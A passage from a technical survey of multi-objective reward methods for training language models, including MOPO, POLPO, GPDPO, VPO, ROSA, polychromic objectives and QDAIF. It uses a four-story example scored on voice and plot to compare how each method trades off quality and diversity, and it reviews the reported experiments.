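*Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (Agnihotri, 2025), a dissertation that includes this work, gives floors high enough to guarantee a Pareto-optimal solution. Developers rarely know those values in advance, so MOPO regularly resets each floor to a fraction of the model's recent performance. If the fraction is 0.9 and the model's plots recently won 60% of comparisons, the new floor is 54%. If the win rate then falls to 54%, the next floor is 48.6%. The floor can therefore slow a decline in plot without stopping it, so the developer's choice of primary component still expresses an important preference.

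In a small test with one dominated and two undominated options, MOPO gave the two undominated options equal probability. Agnihotri and colleagues also trained Zephyr-7B, an open language model, to be helpful, funny and harmless. MOPO scored 0.39 for helpfulness, 0.22 for humor and 0.17 for harmlessness, higher than Rewards-in-Context and MODPO on all three. PARM, a competing method that takes weights from the user, scored 0.31, 0.17 and 0.23. Neither MOPO nor PARM dominates the other, because PARM scored higher on harmlessness but lower on the other two rewards.

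### A front of models and a front of stories

All four papers compare policies, meaning trained models with particular probabilities of writing each output, by their average results. A policy is on the front if no other available policy has averages that dominate its own. The front of outputs for a single prompt is a different object, which here contains A, B and C. Suppose a model can learn to write the four stories in any proportion:

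| What the model writes | Average voice | Average plot | On the front of policies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 9 | 4 | Yes |
| Always B | 4 | 9 | Yes |
| A and B equally often | 6.5 | 6.5 | Yes |
| Always C | 6 | 6 | No |
| A, B and C equally often | 6.3 | 6.3 | No |

A model that always writes A is Pareto-optimal, because any other mix has a lower average for voice. A reader who prefers B would never see it. A model that offers all three undominated stories equally often is not Pareto-optimal, because one that leaves out C has better averages.

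Lu and colleagues also object that fixed weighted sums miss the parts of a front that bend inward, and C lies in such a part of the front of stories. The front of policies need not bend inward, since a developer can choose at random between a model that writes A and one that writes B. Varying the odds produces any average score on the straight line between A and B, and every policy on that line is best, or tied for best, under some weighted sum. Lu and colleagues reply, in effect, that training a single network can still create inward bends, because its average scores depend on its parameters in complicated ways. That is a good reason to adjust the weights during training to get better average scores, but it is not a reason to write C.

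Whether C wins depends on whether the developer averages the scores before or after applying the Chebyshev rule with equal weights. If the developer averages first, an equal mix of A and B falls 2.5 short of the ideal and beats C, which falls 3 short. If the developer applies the rule to each story and then averages the shortfalls, C still falls 3 short, but any mix of A and B falls 5 short. Training on the second calculation would favor C, and the optimal model would write only C.

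## Training only on dominance comparisons

The Chebyshev rule selects C based on a chosen ideal point, and a weighted sum selects A or B based on chosen weights, but dominance requires neither. It ranks both A and C above D and leaves the other four pairs of stories unranked. A few recent methods train a language model on comparisons like these two, so nobody has to decide first how to weigh voice against plot. However, these methods provide no direct training signal from pairs of stories with opposite strengths.

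### Turning a partial order into a loss

*Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* presents a method called Partial-Order Likelihood Policy Optimization (POLPO). It is meant for tasks where a program checks several requirements, so each component is 1 for a pass or 0 for a fail, but the mathematics works for any scores. Each training step has four parts:

1. The model writes a group of outputs for one prompt, and the checkers score every output on every component.
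2. POLPO lists the pairs in which one output dominates the other.
3. It gives each output y the value s(y) = β log[π(y)/π₀(y)], which measures how much more likely the model has become to write y since training began. DPO uses the same quantity.
4. It calculates how likely a random ranking based on these values is to agree with every pair on the list, and updates the model to raise that probability.

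The last part relies on the Plackett-Luce model, which extends the Bradley-Terry model from pairs to whole rankings. It fills the ranking from the top, and at each place it picks one of the remaining outputs with probability proportional to e^s. If a, b, c and d are the values of e^s for the four stories, the ranking A, B, C, D has probability

a/(a + b + c + d) × b/(b + c + d) × c/(c + d).

The two dominance comparisons require only that D come after both A and C. Of the 24 possible rankings, 8 satisfy this, and they are called the linear extensions of the partial order. POLPO adds up their probabilities, and its loss is the negative logarithm of the total.

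B's value cancels out of the total. B can take any place, and in the Plackett-Luce model the order of the other three stories doesn't depend on it. What remains is the probability that D comes last among A, C and D:

ac/(a + c + d) × [1/(a + d) + 1/(c + d)].

At the start of training every s is 0, so a, c and d all equal 1 and the probability is 1/3, the same as 8 out of 24. Training on the two pairs separately with DPO would amount to using 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. That treats the comparisons as independent, but both involve story D, so a ranking that puts D low tends to satisfy both. When a group contains only one comparison, POLPO's loss is the same as DPO's.

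Listing every ranking becomes impractical as the number of outputs grows, since 16 outputs can be ordered in about 21 trillion ways. Many of these orders share the same set of outputs still to be placed, so POLPO calculates one probability for each set, and 16 outputs have only 65,536 sets. In the coding experiments, this calculation added less than 0.1% to the training time.

### Which stories become more likely

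The slope of the loss shows how strongly the first update pushes each story up or down. The two columns below use different scales, so only the pattern within each column matters.

| Story | GRPO on the equally weighted total | POLPO |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.76 | 0.42 |
| B | 0.76 | 0 |
| C | 0.15 | 0.42 |
| D | −1.68 | −0.83 |

POLPO pushes C up as strongly as A, although no weighted sum ranks C first. It doesn't push B, because B doesn't dominate anything in the group, though B's probability may still change because all the stories come from the same network. If we replace D with a story that scores 4 for voice and 5 for plot, POLPO pushes B up and no longer pushes A. As with separate normalization, a weak story that nobody would choose affects which good story the model learns to write.

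These accidents may even out over many groups if the weak drafts are spread evenly over all scores from 0 to 10, because A, B and C would then each dominate 36% of them. But a model's weak drafts probably resemble one another. If they all score about 5 for both voice and plot, C dominates them all while A and B dominate none, and training favors balanced stories.

When a group contains only A, B and C, GRPO on the equally weighted total gives A and B advantages of 0.71 each and C an advantage of −1.41. POLPO finds no dominance pair in this group, so every ranking is acceptable, the loss is zero and the group causes no update. This may be POLPO's most useful property for creative writing, since the training target doesn't favor one undominated story over another.

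The training target also passes the small-improvement test, because in a group of A, A+ and B, the only comparison is A+ over A. However, dominance ignores the size of an improvement, so POLPO treats this pair the same way as a masterpiece and a failed draft. Its loss keeps falling as the model makes A rarer relative to A+. Each story also still has a single value of s, so a trained model can favor one story in an unranked pair.

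### The FizzBuzz experiment

FizzBuzz is a programming exercise in which a program returns "Fizz" for numbers divisible by 3, "Buzz" for numbers divisible by 5, "FizzBuzz" for numbers divisible by both, and the number itself otherwise. *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* uses it to test POLPO on a very small model that fills in three rules, each consisting of a divisor from 2 to 60 and one of the three words. Only two of the roughly 5.5 million possible programs are fully correct. Each program is checked on every number from 1 to 60, so its vector has 60 entries.

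The researchers trained the model for three pairs of divisors, with five runs per pair and up to 512,000 sampled programs per run. The table shows how many runs reached a 90% chance of writing a correct program.

| Training method | 3 and 5 | 3 and 7 | 3 and 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| POLPO | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| POLPO's loss, with programs ranked by number of checks passed | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| GRPO, rewarding the share of checks passed | 3 | 3 | 1 |
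| GRPO, rewarding only complete success | 0 | 0 | 0 |

POLPO needed between 96,000 and 100,000 programs on average. GRPO with a reward only for complete success never started learning, because a model that has not yet written a correct program gets the same reward for everything it writes. In a smaller search, with divisors only up to 15, this version of GRPO succeeded in all five runs, but it needed about 131,000 programs compared with POLPO's 82,000.

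Scoring programs by the share of checks they passed failed for a different reason. With 3 and 11 as the divisors, 33 is the only number up to 60 that should return "FizzBuzz". After 153,600 programs, the model trained on this score got 98% of the checks right on average, but had a 0.03% chance of getting 33 right. With POLPO, that chance was 99.28%.

For example, one program has rules for 3 and 11 but not 33, so it fails one check and passes 59. Another has rules for 3 and 33 but not 11, so it fails on 11, 22, 44 and 55 and passes 56. A count of passed checks ranks the first program higher, so training on it discourages the second, even though only the second has the rule for 33. A dominance comparison leaves the two unranked because each passes a check that the other fails.

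### Coding and instruction following

The same paper then tested POLPO on language models using two datasets, MBPP and IFM5. MBPP contains short Python problems with three tests each, and IFM5 contains prompts with up to five constraints that a program can check, such as required words or formats. The table shows the percentage of answers that passed every test or met every constraint, averaged over three training runs.

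| Training method | MBPP, 0.6-billion-parameter model | MBPP, 4-billion-parameter model | IFM5, 4-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0 | 62.4 | 27.1 |
| GRPO, complete success only | 41.5 | 66.5 | 56.4 |
| GRPO, share of checks passed | 42.5 | 66.6 | 57.1 |
| DPO on each dominance pair | 39.7 | 66.3 | 61.0 |
| POLPO | 44.7 | 67.9 | 61.3 |

POLPO came first in all three columns, but the reason seems to vary. On IFM5, DPO on the same dominance pairs did almost as well, so most of the gain over GRPO came from the comparisons. On MBPP, DPO on those pairs did no better than GRPO, which suggests that POLPO's gain there came from the joint loss.

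Two more variants on MBPP each kept only POLPO's loss or only its dominance comparisons. Neither matched POLPO, and the paper concludes that the gain appears to need both parts. The evidence is weaker than it looks because both variants used GRPO's learning rate. POLPO's rate was 2.5 times as high for the small model and 5 times as high for the larger one.

Unranked pairs also played a limited role in these experiments. On MBPP, at most about 7% of groups contained both a dominance pair and a pair with conflicting results. The share was 14–23% on two harder coding datasets. On three instruction-following datasets, it was 9–31% before training and 0.5–12% afterward. In most of the other groups, the outputs either formed a ranking with ties or all had identical results.

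All these tasks have checkable requirements, and an answer that meets every requirement dominates any answer that doesn't. Two programs with different faults are unranked against each other, but a correct program dominates both. With stories, A and B could both be finished, and there may be no possible story that has both the best voice and the best plot. Nobody has shown that POLPO helps a model write better stories or a wider range of them.

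### Comparisons hidden in discarded outputs

A developer can also add dominance comparisons to an ordinary scalar method. *GPDPO* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) starts from GD²PO, a successor to GDPO. GD²PO discards any output with a positive advantage on one component and a negative advantage on another, on the reasoning that such outputs give the model contradictory training signals.

The four stories average 6 for voice and 5.75 for plot. A is above average for voice and below average for plot, and B is the reverse, so GD²PO discards both and keeps C and D. The filter is meant to remove confusing signals, but here it removes the two stories with the most striking strengths.

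Xu and colleagues point out that a discarded output can still be plainly better or worse than another output in the group. A dominates D, for example. Their method, GPDPO, keeps the filter but collects every dominance pair that includes at least one discarded output. For each pair it adds the loss

−log σ( β [u(better) − u(worse)] ),

where u is the average change in the log probability of the output's tokens since the model wrote the group. Only discarded outputs receive an update from this loss. In the example, GPDPO pushes A up and uses D as a fixed point of comparison. B still gets nothing.

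Xu and colleagues tested the idea on models learning to call software tools. One setup rewarded correct calls and longer reasoning, up to a limit, and another also rewarded correct formatting. With two rewards, 88% of the discarded outputs dominated or were dominated by at least one other output in their group, and 23% matched the structure of the correct answer exactly. With three rewards, the figures were 87% and 27%. The filter's decisions were also unstable, as enlarging the group from 4 outputs to 64 changed the decision for 16% of outputs with two rewards and 27% with three.

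| Model size and number of rewards | GPDPO accuracy | Best competing method |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters, two rewards | 64.99% | 62.48% |
| 4 billion parameters, two rewards | 66.00% | 65.49% |
| 1.7 billion parameters, three rewards | 63.32% | 62.48% |
| 4 billion parameters, three rewards | 65.33% | 64.15% |

The test had 597 questions, so these leads are only 3 to 15 questions, and each result comes from a single training run. Replacing the dominance pairs with pairs ordered by total reward gives a more informative comparison. With two rewards, this change lowered the smaller model's accuracy from 64.99% to 61.81%, slightly below GD²PO without any extra pairs. This suggests that the choice of pairs mattered, not just the added loss, though this result also comes from a single run. Like POLPO, GPDPO has only been tried on tasks with checkable answers.

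### Too many components, too few comparisons

POLPO cannot learn from a group without a dominance pair, and GPDPO's additional loss is zero in that case. How often this happens depends on the number of components. Suppose there are d of them, all independent, with scores fine enough that ties never occur. For two random outputs, the first has the higher score on any given component with probability 1/2. It wins on all d components with probability 2^(−d), and it loses on all of them with the same probability. Dominance therefore ranks a random pair with probability

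2 × 2^(−d) = 2^(1−d).

| Components | Pairs ranked | Expected ranked pairs in a group of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 14 |
| 3 | 25% | 7 |
| 5 | 6.25% | 1.75 |
| 11 | 0.1% | 0.03 |

With 11 independent components, at least 97% of groups of eight would contain no pair in which one output dominates the other. If the components were positively correlated, dominance would rank more pairs.

Coarse scores also produce more ranked pairs. If each component is a pass or a fail with equal probability, ties are common, and a tie on one component doesn't prevent dominance. The probability of a ranked pair becomes 2 × [(3/4)^d − (1/2)^d], which is 41% with five components, up from 6% without ties. This partly explains why at most about 1.3% of groups in the POLPO experiments had conflicting results and no dominance pair. A developer could get more comparisons between stories by replacing grades out of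 ten with passes and fails. But if the pass mark for voice were 6, A's 9 would count the same as C's 6.

Larger groups make it more likely that one story will dominate another, but they don't change which pairs dominance can rank. Training on dominance comparisons can teach a model to prefer a good story to one that is worse in every respect, but the training signal shrinks as the model stops writing the worse stories. A scalar method would still rank the good stories against each other. The lack of a signal from dominance is a defect only if the model still has something to learn from those rankings.

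### Asking judges for a partial order

POLPO's loss accepts any set of comparisons that forms a partial order, including one from a human judge, so the comparisons don't have to be based on dominance. A judge could rank B above D, a pair that dominance leaves unranked, and still decline to rank A against B. Training on these judgments avoids the invented trade-off of a weighted sum without leaving too many pairs unranked, as dominance does.

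Preference datasets rarely contain such judgments. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) criticize the usual procedure, in which a person sees two answers and has to pick one. This procedure assumes that one answer is always better, so the person cannot report that the two are incomparable. If shown the same pair again, the person may pick at random and reverse the earlier choice.

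Benavoli and colleagues model a machine that learns what someone wants from their choices and decides when to defer to them. They prove that a person who must choose between incomparable options will look less than fully rational to the machine. The machine attributes the resulting inconsistency to the person, although the forced choice causes it.

Forced choices can turn consistent judgments into a circle. Suppose an editor prefers A+ to A and can't rank B against either. If the form requires an answer and the editor flips a coin each time, there is a one in four chance that A beats B and B beats A+, which forms a circle with the editor's preference for A+ over A. No complete ranking agrees with all three comparisons, so the set has no linear extension and POLPO's loss is infinite. A developer would have to delete a comparison, and the data wouldn't show which ones came from coin flips.

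Adding a "neither" button would help, but judges may press it because the works are equally good, because they are incomparable, or because they are undecided and might choose after a second reading. POLPO treats all of these as the absence of a comparison. When it builds its own list, it likewise leaves two outputs unordered whether their vectors are identical or in conflict. This is safe because it never invents a preference, but it discards the information in a judgment of equality. If the editor says that A and a lightly reworded copy are equally good, and that A+ is better than A, then A+ should also beat the copy, but the editor would have to tell POLPO so separately.

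Separate buttons for "equal", "can't be compared" and "not sure" would record more, but only if judges used them consistently. The philosophical dispute makes this harder, because someone who thinks every hard case conceals a true ranking would never press "can't be compared". It is probably more reliable to follow each "neither" with the small-improvement test, which asks the judge to choose between B and A+, a slightly better version of A. But a judge who is very unsure would still give the same answers as one who finds the works incomparable.

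### Whether language models recognize unranked pairs

Training needs so many comparisons that a developer would probably ask a language model to supply them. If that model always picked a winner, it would bring back the forced choice. In *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026) tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open model OSS-120B on questions about stated preferences. Some questions could not be answered from the information given, and to be correct on those, a model had to say that it couldn't determine the answer.

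All four models did much worse on unanswerable questions than on matching answerable ones, with accuracy close to zero in several settings. One task gave a ranking of individual items and asked which of two bundles was better. In the hard cases, neither bundle was at least as good as the other item by item, so the ranking did not determine which was better. The models nearly always chose the bundle with the single best item, even when it had only 1 item and the other had 20. They seldom mentioned that this was an assumption.

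Another task listed some comparisons and asked whether one item was preferred to another. The answer was yes or no if a chain of comparisons connected the two, and otherwise the pair was unranked. Gemini and Claude tended to answer yes or no even for unranked pairs. Sometimes they counted how many other items each one beat, and sometimes they rejected the list as faulty. GPT-5.2 and OSS-120B stopped searching too early and declared pairs unranked when a chain existed. A model that often calls pairs unranked therefore does not necessarily recognize which pairs are unranked.

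Offering "there is not enough information to decide" as an answer choice helped on some tasks. On the task with chains, it made Gemini better at spotting unranked pairs, but Claude began to choose it even when the answer was available. Letting the models write code removed errors caused by long lists but did not help with the bundles, where the models wrote the same unstated assumption into their programs.

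Hosseini and colleagues asked the models logic questions about somebody else's stated preferences and did not ask them to judge stories. Their scoring also doesn't separate items that are truly incomparable from items whose ranking is merely unknown, and newer models may do better. Still, the bundle results give developers a specific failure to check for. A judge that always rewards the single best quality would rank A above C for its voice and never mark the two as hard to compare.

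### Circular preferences and missing ones

Some researchers respond to inconsistent choices by giving up transitivity instead. A general preference model takes two outputs together and predicts how often readers would choose the first. Its predictions for the two orders of a pair must add up to 100%, but predictions across pairs need not fit any ranking, so they can form a cycle like the earlier preferences among jokes P, Q and R.

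A model that allows cyclic preferences still compares every pair, whereas a partial order keeps transitivity but allows some comparisons to be missing. If poem A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, the three verdicts conflict, but three incomparable poems have no verdicts between them.

A general preference model can nevertheless reproduce the pattern of the small-improvement test. It can predict that 95% of readers choose A+ over A, while 50% choose A over B and 50% choose A+ over B. No Bradley-Terry model can do this. Some methods then train toward a mix of outputs that no other mix beats more than half the time. Here, any mix of A+ and B qualifies, but a mix that includes A does not, because A+ would beat it. A reader may also reasonably choose A+ or B but not A, whether or not the works are truly incomparable.

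The result depends on a split of exactly 50%. If 52% of readers choose A+ over B, the only unbeaten policy is to write A+ every time, so a majority that could easily be due to chance removes B. Some of those readers may have had no preference and chose only because the form required it. If they could have answered "neither", a partial order could have left A+ and B unranked, and the comparison would not have pushed the model toward either.

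## Rewarding a set of outputs instead of one

Neither story A nor story B dominates the other, so methods that train only on dominance get no training signal from comparing them. Other methods score a set of stories as a whole, so a model that has already written A can get a higher reward for adding B than for writing A again.

### How VPO scores a set

Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues introduced Vector Policy Optimization (VPO) in May 2026. It trains a model to write several answers to a prompt in one output, three in their experiments. Because the model writes the answers one after another, it can make each new answer different from the earlier ones. Each training step has four parts:

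1. The model writes eight outputs for the same prompt, each containing a set of three answers, and the developer's reward functions give every answer a vector.
2. The algorithm draws 100 random weightings from a Dirichlet distribution, set so that all combinations of weights that add up to 1 are equally likely.
3. For each weighting, it finds the highest weighted sum in the set. The average of these 100 maximums is the reward for the set.
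4. GRPO compares the eight rewards and gives every token in an output the same advantage.

The reward for a set S is therefore an estimate of

R(S) = average over w of max over y in S of ( w₁r₁(y) + … + w_d r_d(y) ),

where d is the number of components. The method needs both the random weights and the maximum. If a set contains only one answer, the random weights average out, and the reward is the equally weighted total. If the weights are fixed, the maximum depends only on the top-scoring answer, so a set gains nothing from a second answer with different strengths.

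Drawing more than a few weightings makes little difference. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues retrained one model with 1, 4, 16 and 100 weightings per prompt, and only the version with a single weighting did clearly worse.

### What the four stories earn

With two components, the weight w on voice is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. A's weighted sum averages 6.5, and adding a second copy of A doesn't change that average. C always scores 6, which beats A when w is below 0.4. A set of A and C therefore scores 6 for 40% of the weights and averages 7.5 for the rest, which gives 6.9 overall. B beats A on half of the weights, and by a much larger margin than C does.

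| Set | Reward |
|---|---|
| A and another copy of A | 6.5 |
| A and D | 6.5 |
| A and C | 6.9 |
| A and B | 7.75 |
| A, B and C | 7.75 |
| A, B and D | 7.75 |

VPO rewards sets whose outputs contrast with each other. C is useful next to A alone but adds nothing once B is there, because C isn't a supported output. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues prove this in general: a set large enough to hold every supported output earns the maximum reward only if it contains them all, and unsupported outputs are never necessary. Even a supported story may add little. For example, one that scored 7 for both voice and plot would raise the reward for A and B from 7.75 to 7.80.

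Once a set of three contains A and B, the reward is the same whether the third item is C, D or a second copy of A. An output with A, B and D would earn a higher reward than one with A and two copies of C. Because every token in an output gets the same advantage, training would then make D more likely along with A and B.

Adding C would improve the set's score under a different rule. If we replace the weighted sum with the Chebyshev rule and keep the same random weights, the best story in the set falls short of the ideal by an average of 1.25 when the set contains only A and B, and 1.125 when it also contains C. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues accept that nonlinear rules would reward balanced outputs, but their proofs don't cover such rules.

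After a small revision turns A into A+, the best pair still includes B. A+ and B together earn 7.85, compared with 7.75 for A and B and 6.7 for A and A+, so the reward favors keeping A+ and B and dropping A. But each set still gets a single number, so the reward ranks or ties any two sets. For sets of one, it ranks A+ above B, just as the equally weighted total does. VPO changes which stories a model writes together, but not how two stories compare on their own.

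### Results on search

Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues tested VPO mainly on four tasks with checkable answers. MuSiQue questions require two to four facts from 20 paragraphs, with separate rewards for citing each relevant paragraph and for the final answer. In Maze, a route can reach either the gold or the diamonds within the step limit, but not both. EUREQA answers consist of five hidden names in a chain of clues, and ToolRL tests calls to software tools. The table shows best@30, the average score of the best of 30 answers under one fixed weighting.

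| Method | MuSiQue | Maze | EUREQA | ToolRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model, one answer per output | 0.423 | 0.714 | 0.153 | 0.123 |
| GRPO | 0.728 | 0.432 | 0.236 | 0.925 |
| GRPO with random weights | 0.728 | 0.432 | 0.237 | 0.907 |
| Max@k | 0.802 | 0.577 | 0.237 | 0.954 |
| Multi-RLVR | 0.633 | 0.436 | 0.267 | 0.905 |
| VPO | 0.832 | 0.593 | 0.279 | 0.952 |

VPO beat GRPO on all four tasks, even though GRPO had trained on the weighting used for the test. VPO's answers were also more varied. On MuSiQue, 85.3% of groups of three VPO answers contained more than one distinct reward vector, compared with 45.4% before training and 10.8% for GRPO. Sampling from GRPO more randomly didn't bring its best@30 score up to VPO's.

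It is less clear how much of the gain comes from the reward vector. Max@k trains on a scalar reward but optimizes for the best of several independent answers. It achieved about 70% of VPO's gain over GRPO on MuSiQue and did slightly better than VPO on ToolRL. Like VPO, Multi-RLVR produces three answers in one output, but it uses fixed weights instead of random ones and adds up the three scores instead of taking the highest. The study has no baseline with three answers, fixed weights and the highest score, which would have isolated the effect of the random weights. Each result also comes from a single training run.

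The Maze results show a limit of all these methods. With three attempts, VPO scored 0.512 and the untrained model scored 0.341, but with 30 attempts the untrained model beat every trained one. Training therefore made good routes more common but lost some of the best ones.

On Maze, a model that received the weights in its prompt collapsed. It scored 0.205 with either three or six answers, whether the weights were equal or random. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues conclude that giving a model explicit weights doesn't necessarily produce distinct behavior. But this model did worse than the untrained one, which suggests that its training failed. MO-ODPO, which also puts weights in the prompt, worked on chat and summarization, so the Maze result is weak evidence against the approach in general.

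VPO does worse than GRPO when there is only one attempt. In separate MuSiQue runs, a single answer scored 0.663 on average with VPO and 0.735 with GRPO. When a 7-billion-parameter model was trained on programming problems, GRPO also solved more problems on the first attempt, but VPO overtook it as the number of attempts grew. The researchers then used both trained versions in an evolutionary search, which repeatedly revises earlier programs, on 32 hard problems that neither version had solved in 30 attempts. Over 200 rounds, the search with VPO kept finding new solutions, while the search with GRPO soon stalled.

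In all these tests, the developer knows the final weighting in advance. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues say they are not trying to serve unknown preferences. They argue that an answer with a low score under the final weights may lead to a better one, and that training on those weights alone would suppress it too early. The search still ends by picking the answer with the highest weighted sum. This argument supports using sets to improve search, and it would be just as strong if every pair of works had a true ranking. A set can also be useful for offering a reader incomparable stories, but that needs a separate argument and a last step other than picking the highest sum.

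### When the components agree

The test closest to judging creative work used UltraFeedback, a collection of general prompts for chat models, and had the least encouraging result. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues scored the answers with a learned reward model that rates instruction following, truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and overall quality, but the final weighting counted only overall quality.

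| Method | Best@1 | Best@10 | Best@50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.700 | 0.730 | 0.741 |
| GRPO | 0.741 | 0.768 | 0.779 |
| Multi-RLVR | 0.730 | 0.770 | 0.780 |
| VPO | 0.700 | 0.763 | 0.776 |

VPO did no better than the untrained model when allowed one answer, but almost as well as the scalar methods when allowed 50. It gained the most from extra answers, largely because its single-answer performance was so far below theirs.

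The five ratings had an average correlation of 0.95 across VPO's answers and 0.82 across GRPO's. On Maze, MuSiQue and EUREQA, the averages were below 0.4. If one answer is best under nearly every weighting, adding a second can hardly raise the set's reward, so VPO has little to gain. VPO can still beat GRPO when the correlation is high, as it did on ToolRL, where the reward components had a correlation of 0.86 in VPO's answers.

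The correlations may also overstate how much the ratings agree. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues pooled answers to all 200 prompts, and a prompt that is easy to answer well probably raises all five ratings together. VPO benefits only when the ratings disagree about which answers to the same prompt are better. The researchers also measured the correlations after training, and training could have changed them.

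Even so, this result deserves more weight for creative writing than the gains on mazes and citations. In Maze, the researchers designed the trade-off by placing gold and diamonds in opposite corners. With stories, the component scores would probably come from a model judge, which tends to let one quality affect its score for another. If the scores for voice and plot rise and fall together, VPO would lower the quality of the first attempt and add little variety. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues did not test VPO on fiction or poetry, so a developer would first need to check whether the component scores rank stories for the same prompt differently.

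### Uncertainty about the reward

A developer may also be unsure which reward function is right. *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues, 2026) treats diversity as the sensible response to that uncertainty. Its method, Randomized Objectives, Set Actions (ROSA), starts with a probability distribution over reward functions, which could represent different readers, several unreliable judges or different interpretations of a vague request. The model writes n answers independently. ROSA takes the best answer's score under each reward function, then averages those scores over the distribution. VPO's reward is a special case in which each random weighting is one reward function.

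Suppose Maya likes only A and Tom likes only B, and the model is equally likely to be writing for either. If it writes A with probability p and B otherwise, it pleases the reader half the time whatever p is, so ordinary training has no reason to keep both stories. With two independent attempts, the chance that at least one pleases the reader is

0.5 + p(1 − p).

This peaks at 75% when p is one half. The best model under ROSA therefore has to write both stories, even though ROSA has no separate bonus for variety.

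The shares also depend on n. If the reader is Maya 70% of the time, the best model under the formula that GX-Chen and colleagues derive writes A 70% of the time for n = 2 and 57% for n = 4. The choice of n can even determine whether a minority taste is represented at all. With three readers whose probabilities are 50%, 40% and 10%, the least likely reader's favorite story gets none of the output at n = 2 but about 10% at n = 4.

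ROSA also credits each answer with the amount the set's reward would drop without it. With VPO's random weights, in a group of A, B and C, A and B each get a credit of 0.85 and C gets none. In a group of A, A and B, neither copy of A gets any credit, because removing one leaves the other and the reward doesn't drop, while B gets 1.25. VPO can't distinguish between answers this way because all the answers in an output share one advantage.

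Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues value writing the answers in sequence because it lets the model see its earlier ones. GX-Chen and colleagues object that this requires long outputs in a strict format, and they note that researchers dispute whether it helps current models. A ROSA-trained model asked for one story would write either A or B by chance, while a VPO-trained model would write both, and somebody would have to choose between them.

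In one experiment, GX-Chen and colleagues trained a model on math problems with four reward functions, each of which accepted only correct solutions in its own length range. Ordinary training produced mostly solutions of 400 to 1,600 characters. ROSA produced solutions in all four ranges and was just as accurate overall. In another experiment, eight judges scored each solution, but only six, three or one of them had the right answer, and the learner had no information about which ones. ROSA handled the bad judges better than either ordinary training or training on the lowest of the eight scores.

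Each reward function in ROSA still ranks or ties every pair of stories. The distribution over these functions gives the probability that each ranking applies, which suits disagreement between readers and the view that a true ranking exists but nobody knows it. It could also represent the range of weightings in the vagueness account. A reader who finds A and B on a par isn't unsure which ranking is correct, so for that reader the distribution would only be a practical way to get both stories written.

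### Multiplying reward by diversity

VPO and ROSA count a difference between answers only if it affects a reward, while a polychromic objective measures variety separately. *Polychromic Objectives for Reinforcement Learning* (Hamid, Orney and colleagues, 2025) multiplies a set's average reward by a diversity score between 0 and 1. In the experiments, this score was the fraction of distinct attempts in the set, or zero if all were alike. Every attempt in the set gets the same advantage, so a failed attempt can become more likely if it makes a successful set more varied.

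The table below gives each story its equally weighted total and counts any two different stories as distinct.

| Set | VPO's reward | Average times diversity |
|---|---|---|
| A, A, A | 6.5 | 0 |
| A, A, B | 7.75 | 4.3 |
| A, B, D | 7.75 | 5.8 |
| A, B, C | 7.75 | 6.3 |

The product gives the model a reason to write C as the third story, but it also rates D above a second copy of A. Three different stories that all scored as low as D would earn 4.5, more than a set of two copies of A and one of B. GX-Chen and colleagues criticize multiplicative objectives for this reason. In their analysis, a varied but weaker policy can rank above a stronger one, so the best policy under such an objective may not have the highest average reward. Whether that is a fault depends on why the developer wants variety, since a weak story like D may help a model explore during training but is of no use to a reader.

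Hamid and colleagues mainly tested small neural networks that navigate grid worlds, where two attempts count as distinct if they visit different rooms. When the task was to reach a named object, the polychromic method succeeded 80.2% of the time, compared with 46.2% for PPO, the standard algorithm it modifies, and 73.0% for REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm. When the researchers moved the starting point to a different room, the success rates were 60.6%, 21.1% and 41.3%, respectively. In a separate task of finding triangles in a graph, the polychromic method produced more new triangles than PPO but also slightly more invalid ones.

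These results support variety as a means of exploration. They provide little evidence about stories, because differences between stories are harder to check than visits to different rooms. If any change of wording counts as a difference, a copy of A with one altered sentence would be as good a second story as B. Some creative-writing methods also multiply quality by diversity, and their results depend heavily on how they measure diversity.

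### Competition within a niche

An older approach keeps different kinds of output from competing at all. Quality-diversity algorithms divide the possible outputs into niches and search for the best one in each. *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* (2023) applied this idea to opinion pieces, short stories and poems, using language models both to write the texts and to judge them. Its method, QDAIF, searches for good texts without training the model that writes them. It stores the texts in a grid called an archive. For stories about a spy and a politician, one axis ran from romance to horror and the other from a happy ending to a tragic one. The search repeats four steps:

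1. It picks a text from the archive at random.
2. It puts that text in a prompt as an example, and a language model writes a new one.
3. Another language model rates the new text's quality and decides where it belongs on each axis.
4. The new text enters the archive if its cell is empty or if it has a higher quality score than the text already there.

When the researchers added up the best quality score in each cell, QDAIF beat the alternatives, including a search for quality alone. That total favors a method built to fill the cells, but human readers who rated a sample agreed reasonably well with the model judge.

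Suppose we sort the four stories into three niches: strong voice, strong plot and balanced. A is the only story in the first niche, and B is the only one in the second. C and D share the third, where C wins. The archive then holds A, B and C, which make up the whole Pareto front. C is included because it competes only with other balanced stories. If A+ arrives, it replaces A, and B stays. The archive ranks A+ above A without ranking either against B, so it passes the small-improvement test even though its quality score is a scalar.

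The result depends on how the developer defines the niches. If the niches are genres and all four stories are ghost stories, the archive keeps only one of A and B, whichever came first, because they tie at 6.5. QDAIF ranks stories within a niche as a scalar reward does, but it doesn't compare stories in different niches. If A and B were in different niches, even a large improvement to A would not rank it above B. A poor romance stays in the archive alongside an excellent horror story until a better romance replaces it.

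## How creative-writing methods combine quality, novelty and diversity

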